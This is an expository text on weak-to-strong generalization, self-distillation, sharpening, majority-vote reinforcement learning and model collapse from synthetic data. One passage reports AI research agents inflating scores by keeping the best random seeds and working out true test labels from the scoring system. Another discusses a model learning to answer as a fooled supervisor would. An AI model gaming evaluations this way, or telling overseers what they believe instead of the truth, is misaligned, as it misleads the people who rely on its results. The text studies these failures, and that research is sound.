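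The researchers also trained a linear classifier, using true labels, to read the correct answer from a model's final-layer activations. It was right 72% of the time on the original pretrained model. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels instead gave 82%. Fine-tuning the model on the weak teacher's flawed labels before fitting the classifier made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, raising the classifier's accuracy to 78%. This was higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers after ordinary weak-to-strong training.

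Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining by using students saved at different points in it, 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each copy learned to predict which answers people would judge more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a teacher with about a billion parameters. The earliest copies did worse than their teachers. Later copies did better than their teachers, and then performance levelled off with further pretraining.

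Testing the chain version of the transmission view requires removing the suspected source and seeing whether the gain disappears. This experiment did that, and the gain disappeared. It can't show which part of pretraining mattered, since an early copy is worse at almost everything. Because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each copy, the student had to rely on features that pretraining had already built.

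Yao and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model. In it, a student that starts from random parameters fails to learn a sufficiently hard task even from true labels. A well-pretrained student improves quickly and can surpass its teacher, but its error can't fall below a floor that rises with the teacher's systematic bias.

### Answering as the supervisor would

The labels might elicit the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Tampering with the cameras could make everything look fine when it isn't, and the model might represent the tampering even though nobody watching the screen could tell.

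Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond, and a thief has put a photograph of it in front of the lens. Developers train the model to answer questions about the diamond, using labels from people who watch the screen. The trained model could answer from what it has inferred about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching would answer. The two kinds of model usually give the same answers. When the people are fooled, the second kind fits their labels better, just as the every-fourth-year rule fitted its teacher's labels better than the true calendar did.

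Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments capture this danger only partly, because their students had not specifically learned during pretraining to predict the mistakes of small language models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because so much of their training data comes from people. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes may therefore not hold when the teacher is human.

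The second difference between the experiments and the future problem is that the students' pretraining text, which people wrote, probably included questions much like those in the tests, along with good answers. A superhuman model may have knowledge that nobody has written down, and this could be harder to elicit. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet to teach an image model pretrained without category labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet. But people can easily recognise the objects in those pictures, so the check doesn't show whether knowledge that people lack can be elicited.

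### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the teacher's training data and the student's came from the same source. Jeon and colleagues used different sources, which they compared to a radiologist having to read scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways, and trained the student on those labels. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

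Natural changes in the data had a similar effect. Jeon and colleagues tested ordinary weak-to-strong training on wildlife camera pictures from new places, medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from other periods. The average PGR was 1.8%. On the satellite images, the teacher scored 26.2% and the student trained on its labels scored 25.7%, far below the student's ceiling of 59.7%.

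Their remedy combines three teachers. The student first trains only on examples that all three label the same way. Training then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting each teacher's weight. This raised the average PGR to 16%. The best teacher usually ended up with the most weight, even though the procedure had no true labels for comparing the teachers. That is encouraging, but Li and Cai's two cities show that it can't be guaranteed, because the same teacher outputs can call for different weights depending on what is true.

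Imitation can also harm a student that is already better than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead proposes transferring the difference between a weak small model and a somewhat better one. The method applies the direction of that difference to the large student's own base model to create the teacher. This is meant to pass on the improvement without the small models' limitations.

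A weak teacher may be more useful as a critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. This improved the strong model's answers with and without further training. The weak model doesn't have to solve the problem or give a verdict, and the strong model can use the helpful parts of the criticism.

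### Predicting which labels to trust

Another approach discards the teacher's labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network, which they call a trust function, to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal activations at the end of that answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

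For general-knowledge questions, the trust function was trained on one large collection of exam questions and then selected labels on five others. About 98% of the labels it selected were correct, although the teacher, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 52.6% on the tests. The results below are for a student with 14 billion parameters.

| Model | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
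| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0% |
| Student trained on randomly selected teacher labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student trained on trusted teacher labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Student trained on the same number of true labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

On chess, the student trained on trusted labels beat the one trained on true labels. The two students trained on different puzzles, and the trust function tended to select easier ones. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student still scored 43.6%. Most of the advantage therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The rest may reflect puzzles with more than one good move, because a chess engine often rated the teacher's supposedly wrong moves above the official ones.

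Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a series of students, each of which then taught the next, larger one. The last, with 14 billion parameters, solved 48.2% of the puzzles. Results were weaker with another model family, OLMo 2, where a 7-billion-parameter student scored 41.2% on chess with trusted labels and 52.9% with true ones.

The method needs true labels for a related set of questions, and it works less well when the type of task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It is still useful when answers exist for easy problems but not for hard ones. In a mathematics test, the trust function was trained on easier problems with known answers. Using it raised the score of a student with 8 billion parameters from 18.9% to 26.6% on AIME, a difficult high-school competition. Training on true labels raised the score to 27.4%. But randomly chosen labels from the same teacher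 raised it to 26.0%, so the trust function added only 0.6 percentage points.

In biology, *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between weak judges to train a model that assesses the individual steps of an argument about how changing one gene affects another. Several automatic judges labelled each step, and the method sorted the steps by whether the judges agreed about them and about similar steps. A model trained on a balanced selection of these steps achieved competitive results with fewer labels. Agreement alone can't expose an error that all the judges share, but these judges had some protection because they had access to the true final answer to each question, so only their labels for the steps in between were weak.

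### A PGR of 0.97

AI agents have also devised methods for training a strong student with a weaker teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach a 4-billion-parameter one to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method reached 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000.

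Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on the student's own knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations for a pattern that might separate better answers from worse ones. It gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher, and favoured versions of the student whose verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, combined the teacher's label with the student's initial view, using both as evidence. Suppose the method estimates that the teacher is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of comparison. The teacher prefers answer A, but the untrained student gives B an 80% chance of being better. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8), or about 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. The student then trains on a label that favours B, even though the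 teacher preferred A.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether the results would carry over to mathematics and coding by applying two of the methods with only their settings adjusted. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. That method relied on the student's initial answers, which were much less accurate for code.

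A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78. They say the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped. Nobody has yet shown that the near-perfect result holds for a large model.

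The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. Some repeated training with different random starting points and kept the best result, and some used the scoring system to work out the true test labels. In coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

Even with them removed, 0.97 isn't an ordinary test score, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which the scoring system calculated from true labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. No student trained on those labels, but the agents used scores based on them to guide hundreds of hours of decisions about training. People supervising a superhuman model on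 questions they can't answer would have no such scores.

### Whose warrant do the better answers carry?

In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' general-knowledge tests, the large student scored 79.4% before any training, while its teacher scored 52.6% and the ceiling was 87.0%. The untrained student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore already 26.8/34.4, or 78%. Training on randomly selected teacher labels raises this to 97%, so most of the gap that PGR counts as recovered was closed before the teacher supplied any labels.

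Chess looks different. The pretrained student solved no puzzles before training on the teacher's labels and 38% afterward, though the teacher itself solved only 7%. The student may have already learned some chess in pretraining and only needed to learn what kind of answer to give, or many of the teacher's scattered errors may have averaged out during training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

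A student's answer can draw on both its pretraining and its teacher's labels. Goel and colleagues ask how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy, and answer that the two know different things. When the student is right about a question that its teacher gets wrong, its reliability on that question comes mainly from pretraining, together with whatever it has generalised from the teacher's correct labels. The teacher has also helped to show it what the task is.

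However, pretraining does not give the student an independent check on its teacher. Pretraining consists largely of learning from what people have written, and in Burns and colleagues' experiments the teachers and students all learned from the same pretraining data. If a misconception is common in that data, the teacher may put it into the labels and the student may already share it. The confidence loss would then reinforce the misconception, and a method that combines the two models' views would count the same mistake twice. This would be a laundered error, because the models' agreement would look like confirmation to a user.

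When a student contradicts its teacher, the teacher's track record gives a user little reason to trust the student, and pretraining has no track record on the task until somebody tests the student. Without true answers to check against, the user can't tell whether pretraining has corrected the teacher's mistake or introduced a new one.

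## Models trained on their own answers

Models trained on their own answers, or on those of an identical model, often score higher afterwards. This is surprising because an exact copy of a model has the same information and the same errors as the original. Researchers use the name self-distillation for three different procedures. In the first, the student retrains on the teacher's outputs. In the second, the model uses extra computation to produce each label, for instance by answering a question many times and taking the most common answer. In the third, a researcher puts the correct answer in the teacher's prompt, which gives the teacher information the student lacks.

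According to the chain version of the transmission view, any gain must come from data, prior knowledge, checks or computation. Self-distillation is a hard test of this view because it seems to lack the most obvious source of gain, a better-informed teacher.

### Students of identical teachers

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers, then trained new networks of the same design, with different random starting parameters, to match the first networks' soft labels on the same pictures. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, they tried four sizes of a network called DenseNet, and every student beat its teacher. The error rate fell from 18.25% to 16.95% for the smallest network and from 16.87% to 16.00% for the largest. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, however, three of eight students did slightly worse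 than their teachers. Training further generations of students brought gains that soon levelled off.

These students never saw the true labels, but their teachers were trained on them. Furlanello and colleagues note that such teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so their soft labels still give the right category the highest probability. Language-model teachers, by contrast, were far from predicting the training text perfectly, and self-distillation worked only if the student also trained on the real text.

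The researchers tested how much the resemblances between categories in the soft labels mattered by shuffling the probabilities that the teacher gave to every category except its top choice. The students still beat their teachers, but by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.8 to 1.3. Two students of the same teacher could differ by more than this smaller gain, so the resemblances probably account for most of the benefit.

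Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, gave a mathematical explanation of the effects of self-distillation, in which a model is trained on its own answers. Developers often regularise a model, which means penalising complicated solutions during training. In their setting, the labels split into components, and training keeps a fraction d/(d + c) of each, where d is large for simple patterns and small for intricate ones, and c is the strength of the penalty. Self-distillation shrinks the labels again in the same way.

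Suppose the labels contain a simple pattern of size 10, which is real, and an intricate one of size 6, which is pure noise. Let d be 9 for the simple pattern and 1 for the intricate one, and keep c at 1, although in the full theory it changes from round to round. Ordinary training keeps 90% of the real pattern and 50% of the noise, so it loses 1 unit of the pattern and keeps 3 units of noise, for a squared error of 1² + 3² = 10. One round of self-distillation keeps 81% and 25%, and the error drops to about 5.9. A second round raises it to 7.9 and a third to 12.0, because the student has lost too much of the real pattern.

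Mobahi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in image classifiers. Over more than ten rounds, accuracy on the training pictures kept dropping, while accuracy on new pictures improved at first and then declined. They also proved that, in their setting, a single round of ordinary training on the original labels would produce exactly the same student if the penalty were suitably changed. The teacher is therefore unnecessary in that setting, and the gain comes from the original data and a stronger preference for simple solutions.

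Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, traced the gain to the random starting parameters. Suppose most pictures of cats show both ears and whiskers, but some show only one. Depending on its starting parameters, a network may learn to recognise cats by their ears alone. As *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) explains the idea, the network then memorises the few training pictures without visible ears, because there are too few for it to learn another feature from. A student with different starting parameters might learn to recognise whiskers on its own, and matching the teacher's soft labels makes it learn to recognise ears too, so it ends up resembling an average of two networks.

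In the idealised case that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, self-distillation cuts the error roughly in half. The gains in their experiments were smaller. On CIFAR-100, self-distillation raised the average accuracy of ResNet-34 networks from 71.7% to 73.1%. A student trained on the combined outputs of ten such networks reached 73.7%, so a single teacher of the same design provided most of the benefit of ten.

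The gain recurs with different random starts, so it isn't the kind of luck that would count against the chain version. The pictures always contained evidence about both ears and whiskers, but one round of training used only part of it. The two explanations aren't fully consistent, however. Mobahi and colleagues mathematically analyzed a simpler family of models, and when Allen-Zhu and Li tried self-distillation on models of that family, it generally brought no improvement.

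Similar gains appear when language models learn from scratch. Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, partly to match a teacher of the same size that had trained on the same amount of text. The student was 3.5% better than a model trained without a teacher at predicting text from other sources, and 1.5% better on question-answering tests. The 1.5% gain could be noise, since two 3.8-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed scored 42.9% and 42.2% on those tests, a relative difference of 1.7%. The gain in predicting text is harder to dismiss, but the teacher may well have trained on documents that the student hadn't, because the two drew their text from the same pool in different random orders.

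Lu and Liu also found that the student's improvement on question-answering tests grew steadily as the same-size teacher trained on more text, from slightly below zero with 10 billion tokens to 4.3% with 300 billion. Larger teachers trained on 300 billion tokens helped less, with improvements of 3.5% from a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters and 2.8% from one with 8 billion. A student in pretraining therefore doesn't need a larger teacher, but it benefits from one trained on more text. Students trained only on the teacher's probabilities generally did worse than those also trained on the real text.

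### Sharpening

Sharpening moves probability towards the answers a model already favours. One way to do this is to raise each answer's probability to a power above one and then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions with three possible answers each, and always gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The 60% answer is right on 70 questions, and the 30% answer is right on the other 30. If the model draws one answer per question from these probabilities, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. Sharpening changes that score as follows.

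| Power | Probability of the favourite | Score with one random answer | Confidence in the favourite minus its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 60% | 51% | −10 points |
| 1.5 | 70% | 57% | 0 points |
| 2 | 78% | 61% | +8 points |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | +24 points |
| Full sharpening | 100% | 70% | +30 points |

The score rises by 19 points only because sharpening makes the model give its most likely answer more often. That answer is right 70% of the time in every row, so the model has learned nothing about any question.

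Calibration improves at first, because this model was underconfident about its favourite answers, but it gets steadily worse beyond a power of about 1.5. After full sharpening, the model gives its 30 wrong favourites with the same complete confidence as its 70 right ones. Before sharpening, a user who asked one of those 30 questions five times had an 83% chance of seeing the right answer at least once, and could have identified it with an outside check. Afterwards, the user gets the same wrong answer five times and may take the repetition for confirmation.

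Sharpening can also lower the score. If the favourite were right on only 30 of the questions and wrong on 70, one random answer would score 39% and full sharpening would score 30%. With these probabilities, sharpening breaks even when the favourite is right on about 43% of the questions.

For short answers, a developer can get the model's most likely answer without training, by setting the temperature near zero. This is harder for long answers. Suppose a model begins a solution with "Let" 60% of the time and with "Since" 40% of the time. "Let" leads to two solutions, each with an overall probability of 30%, and "Since" leads to only one, with 40%. A model that picks the likeliest word at each step starts with "Let" and misses the most likely solution. Real solutions run to hundreds of tokens, so there are too many possible solutions for a computer to list. *Self-Improvement in Language Models*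 (2024) therefore uses the term "hidden knowledge" to mean that a model may rate good answers highly even though producing them is computationally hard.

### Paying for the search once

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to produce such answers directly. For each question, the student writes 16 candidate solutions in blocks of 64 tokens. After each block, a frozen copy of the original model scores the candidates by the probability it gives them. When the scores become too uneven, the method drops weak candidates and duplicates strong ones. The student then trains on its own solutions, weighted by the copy's probabilities. Training took 300 steps, each with two questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and used no answer key. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on other GSM8K problems and on MATH500, which is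 harder.

| Model and temperature | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, temperature 1 | 50.3% | 59.3% |
| Untrained, temperature 0.25 | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| Trained, temperature 1 | 73.3% | 86.5% |
| Trained, temperature 0.25 | 78.5% | 91.1% |

Lowering the temperature of the untrained model gives 20 of the 23 points in the headline gain on MATH500. At the lower temperature, training adds 8 points on MATH500 and 15 on GSM8K. Training also gave the student nearly all the benefit of the 16-candidate search, which can be run on the original model without any training. On a slightly larger set of MATH500 problems, the untrained model scored 79.2% when it ran the search for every question, and the trained model scored 78.4% with a single answer.

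On the chain version, the source of the gain would therefore be computation, and the experiment includes a control that tests this. The researchers also trained a student to match the same frozen copy token by token, without the search that weights and replaces candidates. At the lower temperature, this student scored 68.3% on MATH500, no better than the untrained model.

A larger teacher was no better at scoring the candidates. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice, once with its own probabilities and once with those of a 7-billion-parameter model. With its own probabilities, the smaller model improved from 49.8% to 59.9% on MATH500 and from 57.9% to 73.3% on GSM8K. With the larger model's, it reached 58.3% and 67.6%. The gap on MATH500 is within the noise and the gap on GSM8K is about 1.5 standard errors, so the safe conclusion is that the model's own scores did at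 least as well. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that a larger teacher sharpens the student's preferences but also shifts them towards the teacher's.

These scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones once the answers were complete. In eleven measurements, correct candidates' share of the total weight was within half a percentage point of their share of all candidates. So any hidden knowledge the model has does not include the ability to grade its own finished work. All the benefit of the search came from dropping unpromising solutions before they were finished.

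Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually easy to improve. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues mention earlier work in which it got better even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The method also raised MATH500 scores in other models, such as Qwen3-8B-Base, which went from 65.5% to 78.3%. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had little left to sharpen and gained almost nothing from a lower temperature. The strongest version of the training lowered Llama's accuracy from 49.3% to 47.8%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts fell from 69.5% to 63.0%. A milder version, which keeps the student closer to the original probabilities, raised Llama's accuracy to 52.5%.

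### Training on a majority vote

In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers each question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then rewards the attempts that agree with it. A vote among independent teachers removes their scattered errors, but here every answer comes from the same model, so the answers share its systematic errors. With enough attempts, the label is the answer the model was already most likely to give. In the worked example, this training would lead to the last row of the table.

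If the model's favourite answer is usually wrong, the same procedure destroys what accuracy the model had. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, where almost none of the majority answers were correct. During training, the share of attempts that agreed with the majority approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero, so the growing agreement was not a sign of progress. The same study found that taking more attempts per question makes training more stable, but more attempts only identify the model's favourite more reliably and can't correct it.

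*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop. Once a wrong answer wins the vote, training rewards that answer and not the correct ones, so it wins the next vote by a wider margin. A right answer that starts with 30% of the attempts may occasionally win a vote among only a few attempts, but each loss makes the next win less likely. The study found that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing remedies for treating bad labels as a fixed fault, when labels can get worse during training.

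GRPO, a common training method, makes narrow victories especially dangerous. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that if a fraction f of the attempts agrees with the winning answer, each of those attempts gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f). That weight is one third when the winner has 90% of the vote and 3 when it has only 10%, so each matching attempt has more influence when the label is less certain. The paper proposes rewarding an answer only when it wins clearly.

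That helps when the model is visibly unsure. It wouldn't help in the worked example, where the 30 wrong favourites win by the same margin as the 70 right ones. Telling them apart takes information from outside the model, so *Tool Verification* uses a tool to check answers and adjusts the votes accordingly.

### Teachers shown the answer

In many recent methods, the teacher is a copy of the student with a worked solution in its prompt. The student attempts a problem without the solution, and the teacher then computes its own probabilities for each next token in that attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Without the solution in the teacher's prompt, the two sets of probabilities would be identical and the student would learn nothing, so the training signal depends entirely on the inserted text.

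Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured whether this signal pushes the student in the right direction. Using two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, they examined points where an attempt could continue in several ways. They had the student finish many times from each option and counted the successes to estimate which change would most improve its chances. They then compared that change with the one the teacher would cause, giving a score of 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

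| Teacher | 0.6B student, BoolQ | 0.6B student, MMLU | 1.7B student, BoolQ | 1.7B student, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, shown a correct solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Same model, shown a summary of one | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Same model, shown a correct and a wrong solution | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B, shown nothing | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |

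BoolQ tests reading comprehension with yes-or-no questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the smaller student, a copy of itself given a correct solution was a better teacher than a model 13 times its size. Armandpour and colleagues think a small model can make more use of reasoning in its own style. For the larger student, the 8-billion-parameter teacher did best on BoolQ but not on MMLU. The margins of error are around 0.02 to 0.04, so much of this ranking is uncertain.

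All the scores are strikingly close to zero. Many of a teacher's corrections concern style, such as writing "4" instead of "four". The guidance was more useful when the student's attempt was heading for a wrong answer. On BoolQ, the larger student's average score was 0.058 for failing attempts and 0.001 for successful ones. The researchers didn't train any students for this comparison, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a student would gain from guidance with such scores.

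A student may learn nothing even from a teacher that always succeeds. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the student must write a string of zeros and ones that are all the same. With ten digits, a student that chooses at random succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends it at every position, so following its own recommendations always succeeds. But the student can't see the last digit in advance, and that digit is equally likely to be zero or one whatever came before. Averaged over many attempts, the teacher recommends each digit half the time. The student already chooses each digit half the time, so training changes nothing.

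A student may also learn to behave as if it had seen the answer. If the solution to a training problem is 42, the teacher will favour steps that lead to 42, including steps that make no sense to someone who doesn't know the answer. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes how this leakage develops. Early in training, the useful part of the signal dominates and scores rise quickly. As the student gets closer to the teacher, it increasingly learns direct links from particular questions to their answers, which won't help it with new questions.

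*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, reports an experiment in which showing the teacher solutions reduced performance by up to 17% in relative terms for models that reason at length before answering. The review attributes this to the kind of information the teacher gets, not to self-distillation itself. The more of the solution a hint reveals, the greater the risk that the student memorises it. Choosing the demonstration at random from the student's own successes also makes common solutions more common, while rare but correct ones disappear. Sharpening loses minority answers in a similar way.

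Several remedies limit the solution's influence. *MASS* (2026) hides different parts of it from the teacher, so that the student doesn't specialise too narrowly in one line of reasoning. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) lets the solution influence only how much credit or blame each token receives. A separate check of the final answer determines whether the student should make a token more or less likely.

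In *SelFusion* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the extra information is part of the text itself. The models fill in hidden tokens, and the same model makes two passes, one with more of the text visible than the other. The pass with more text isn't always right, so the method uses the true tokens to choose which pass teaches the other at each position. It beat ordinary training on all five tests of following instructions, without a second model. But it relied on the true text throughout, both as training data and to choose the teacher.

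The chain version covers all of these methods if the inserted answer counts as part of the chain. Either a person wrote that answer or a checker selected it from the model's own attempts, so the student's new reliability depends partly on that person or checker. If the answer is wrong, the teacher will guide the student towards the mistake, and a user who is told only that the model taught itself has no reason to suspect the answer.

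## Synthetic data: repetition, selection and outside checks

Putting a worked solution in the teacher's prompt helps only if a person or program has checked that the solution is right. Developers can check training data in the same way, by having a model write far more than they need and keeping what passes. Model-written data, called synthetic data, has a bad reputation mainly because of experiments in which nobody checked the data and each model learned only from the previous model's output.

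### Repetition without a check

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting decline model collapse. The models first lose rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

The mechanism can be seen in a model that is just a bell curve fitted to people's heights, with an average and a variance (the average squared distance from that average). In each round, the current model draws 100 heights from its curve, and a new model fits a curve to those 100 alone. The obvious way to fit the new curve is to use the variance of the 100 samples around their own average, but this comes out slightly too small because samples lie closer to their own average than to the curve's. For n samples, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n of the previous curve's. *Model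 Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) recovers this standard result as the first step of its analysis. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37% of the original.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the curve still collapses. Shumailov and colleagues proved that its variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because random ups and downs multiply. For example, a variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of its starting value. After 100 rounds, a typical chain of models retains about 36% of the original variance, while a few chains with very large variances keep the expected value at 100%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive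 Training* that collapse takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round, so it is slow when each round has millions of samples.

Rare cases disappear sooner than common ones. A sample of 100 often misses something that makes up 1% of the data, and no later model in the chain can then recover it. Suresh and colleagues estimate that a word disappears after a number of rounds roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

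This can happen without a bad teacher, since every curve in the chain is a sensible fit to the data it received. The leap-year teacher's random slips did no lasting harm because the teacher kept applying the true rule. In a chain, one round's random errors become part of the rule that the next teacher applies, so scattered error becomes systematic.

Shumailov and colleagues found a milder version of this in a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a standard collection of text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained a successor on that, and continued for nine generations. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, which means it was choosing between roughly 34 equally likely tokens at each step. Its successors' perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. Later generations mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned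 a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round, performance degraded only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

That last result suggests a simple remedy, which is to keep the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models' error on held-out stories rose with each round when that round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. Purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the difference.

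GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The chain's protection therefore comes from keeping a fixed set of data in the pool, whoever wrote it, and any mistakes in that set stay too.

The bell curve example shows why accumulation works. Suppose each round adds 100 samples to the pool. By round i, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total, so its random sampling error shifts the fitted average by 1/i as much as it would if the batch were the whole pool. The expected loss of variance in that round is 1/i² of 1%. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total expected loss stays below 1.65% after any number of rounds. Turgeman and Tirer prove a bound of 2% for an original set of 100, whatever the size of the later batches.

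Accumulation doesn't always work this well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried it on a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

Keeping the old data limits the damage but can't make the curve more accurate than the first 100 samples allowed, whereas new real data can. According to Turgeman and Tirer, if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small, the fitted curve converges on the true one, even though the real samples aren't labelled as real. The share can even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly enough. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%. Their proofs cover only bell curves, though an experiment with an image generator followed a similar pattern.

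Researchers still disagree about how worrying collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called that collapse, and another cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents it. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions wrongly assume developers throw away all their earlier data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real danger.

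Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result, which *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises. They proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This needn't contradict Turgeman and Tirer's result, because the generator in their model improves from round to round. A generator that never improves keeps adding the same error, and more of its data can't average that error away.

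In these chains, only real data pulls a model towards the truth. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about accumulation in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Accumulation stops noise from building up, but there is no reason to expect a student trained on unchecked outputs to end up better than the first model.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a teacher answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. A checker passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 36 right answers and 6 wrong ones. About 86% of the kept answers are right, compared with 40% of the teacher's original answers. Now suppose a second checker also passes 90% of the right answers, but shares many of the teacher's mistakes and passes 60% of the wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so only half of the kept answers are right. A developer who tested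 the two checkers only on right answers would see no difference between them.

Training on the kept answers and repeating the process can raise the share of right answers further, depending on whether the checker's errors are scattered or systematic. Suppose the teacher gets each question right in 40% of its attempts, and each student exactly reproduces the mix of answers the checker kept. The share of right answers then changes as follows.

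| Checker | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 10% of wrong answers, at random | 40% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Passes 60% of wrong answers, at random | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Always passes the same 10% of wrong answers | 40% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Always passes the same 60% of wrong answers | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a checker errs at random, a wrong answer that passes one round may be rejected in the next. But if it always accepts the same wrong answers, they pass every round along with the right ones.

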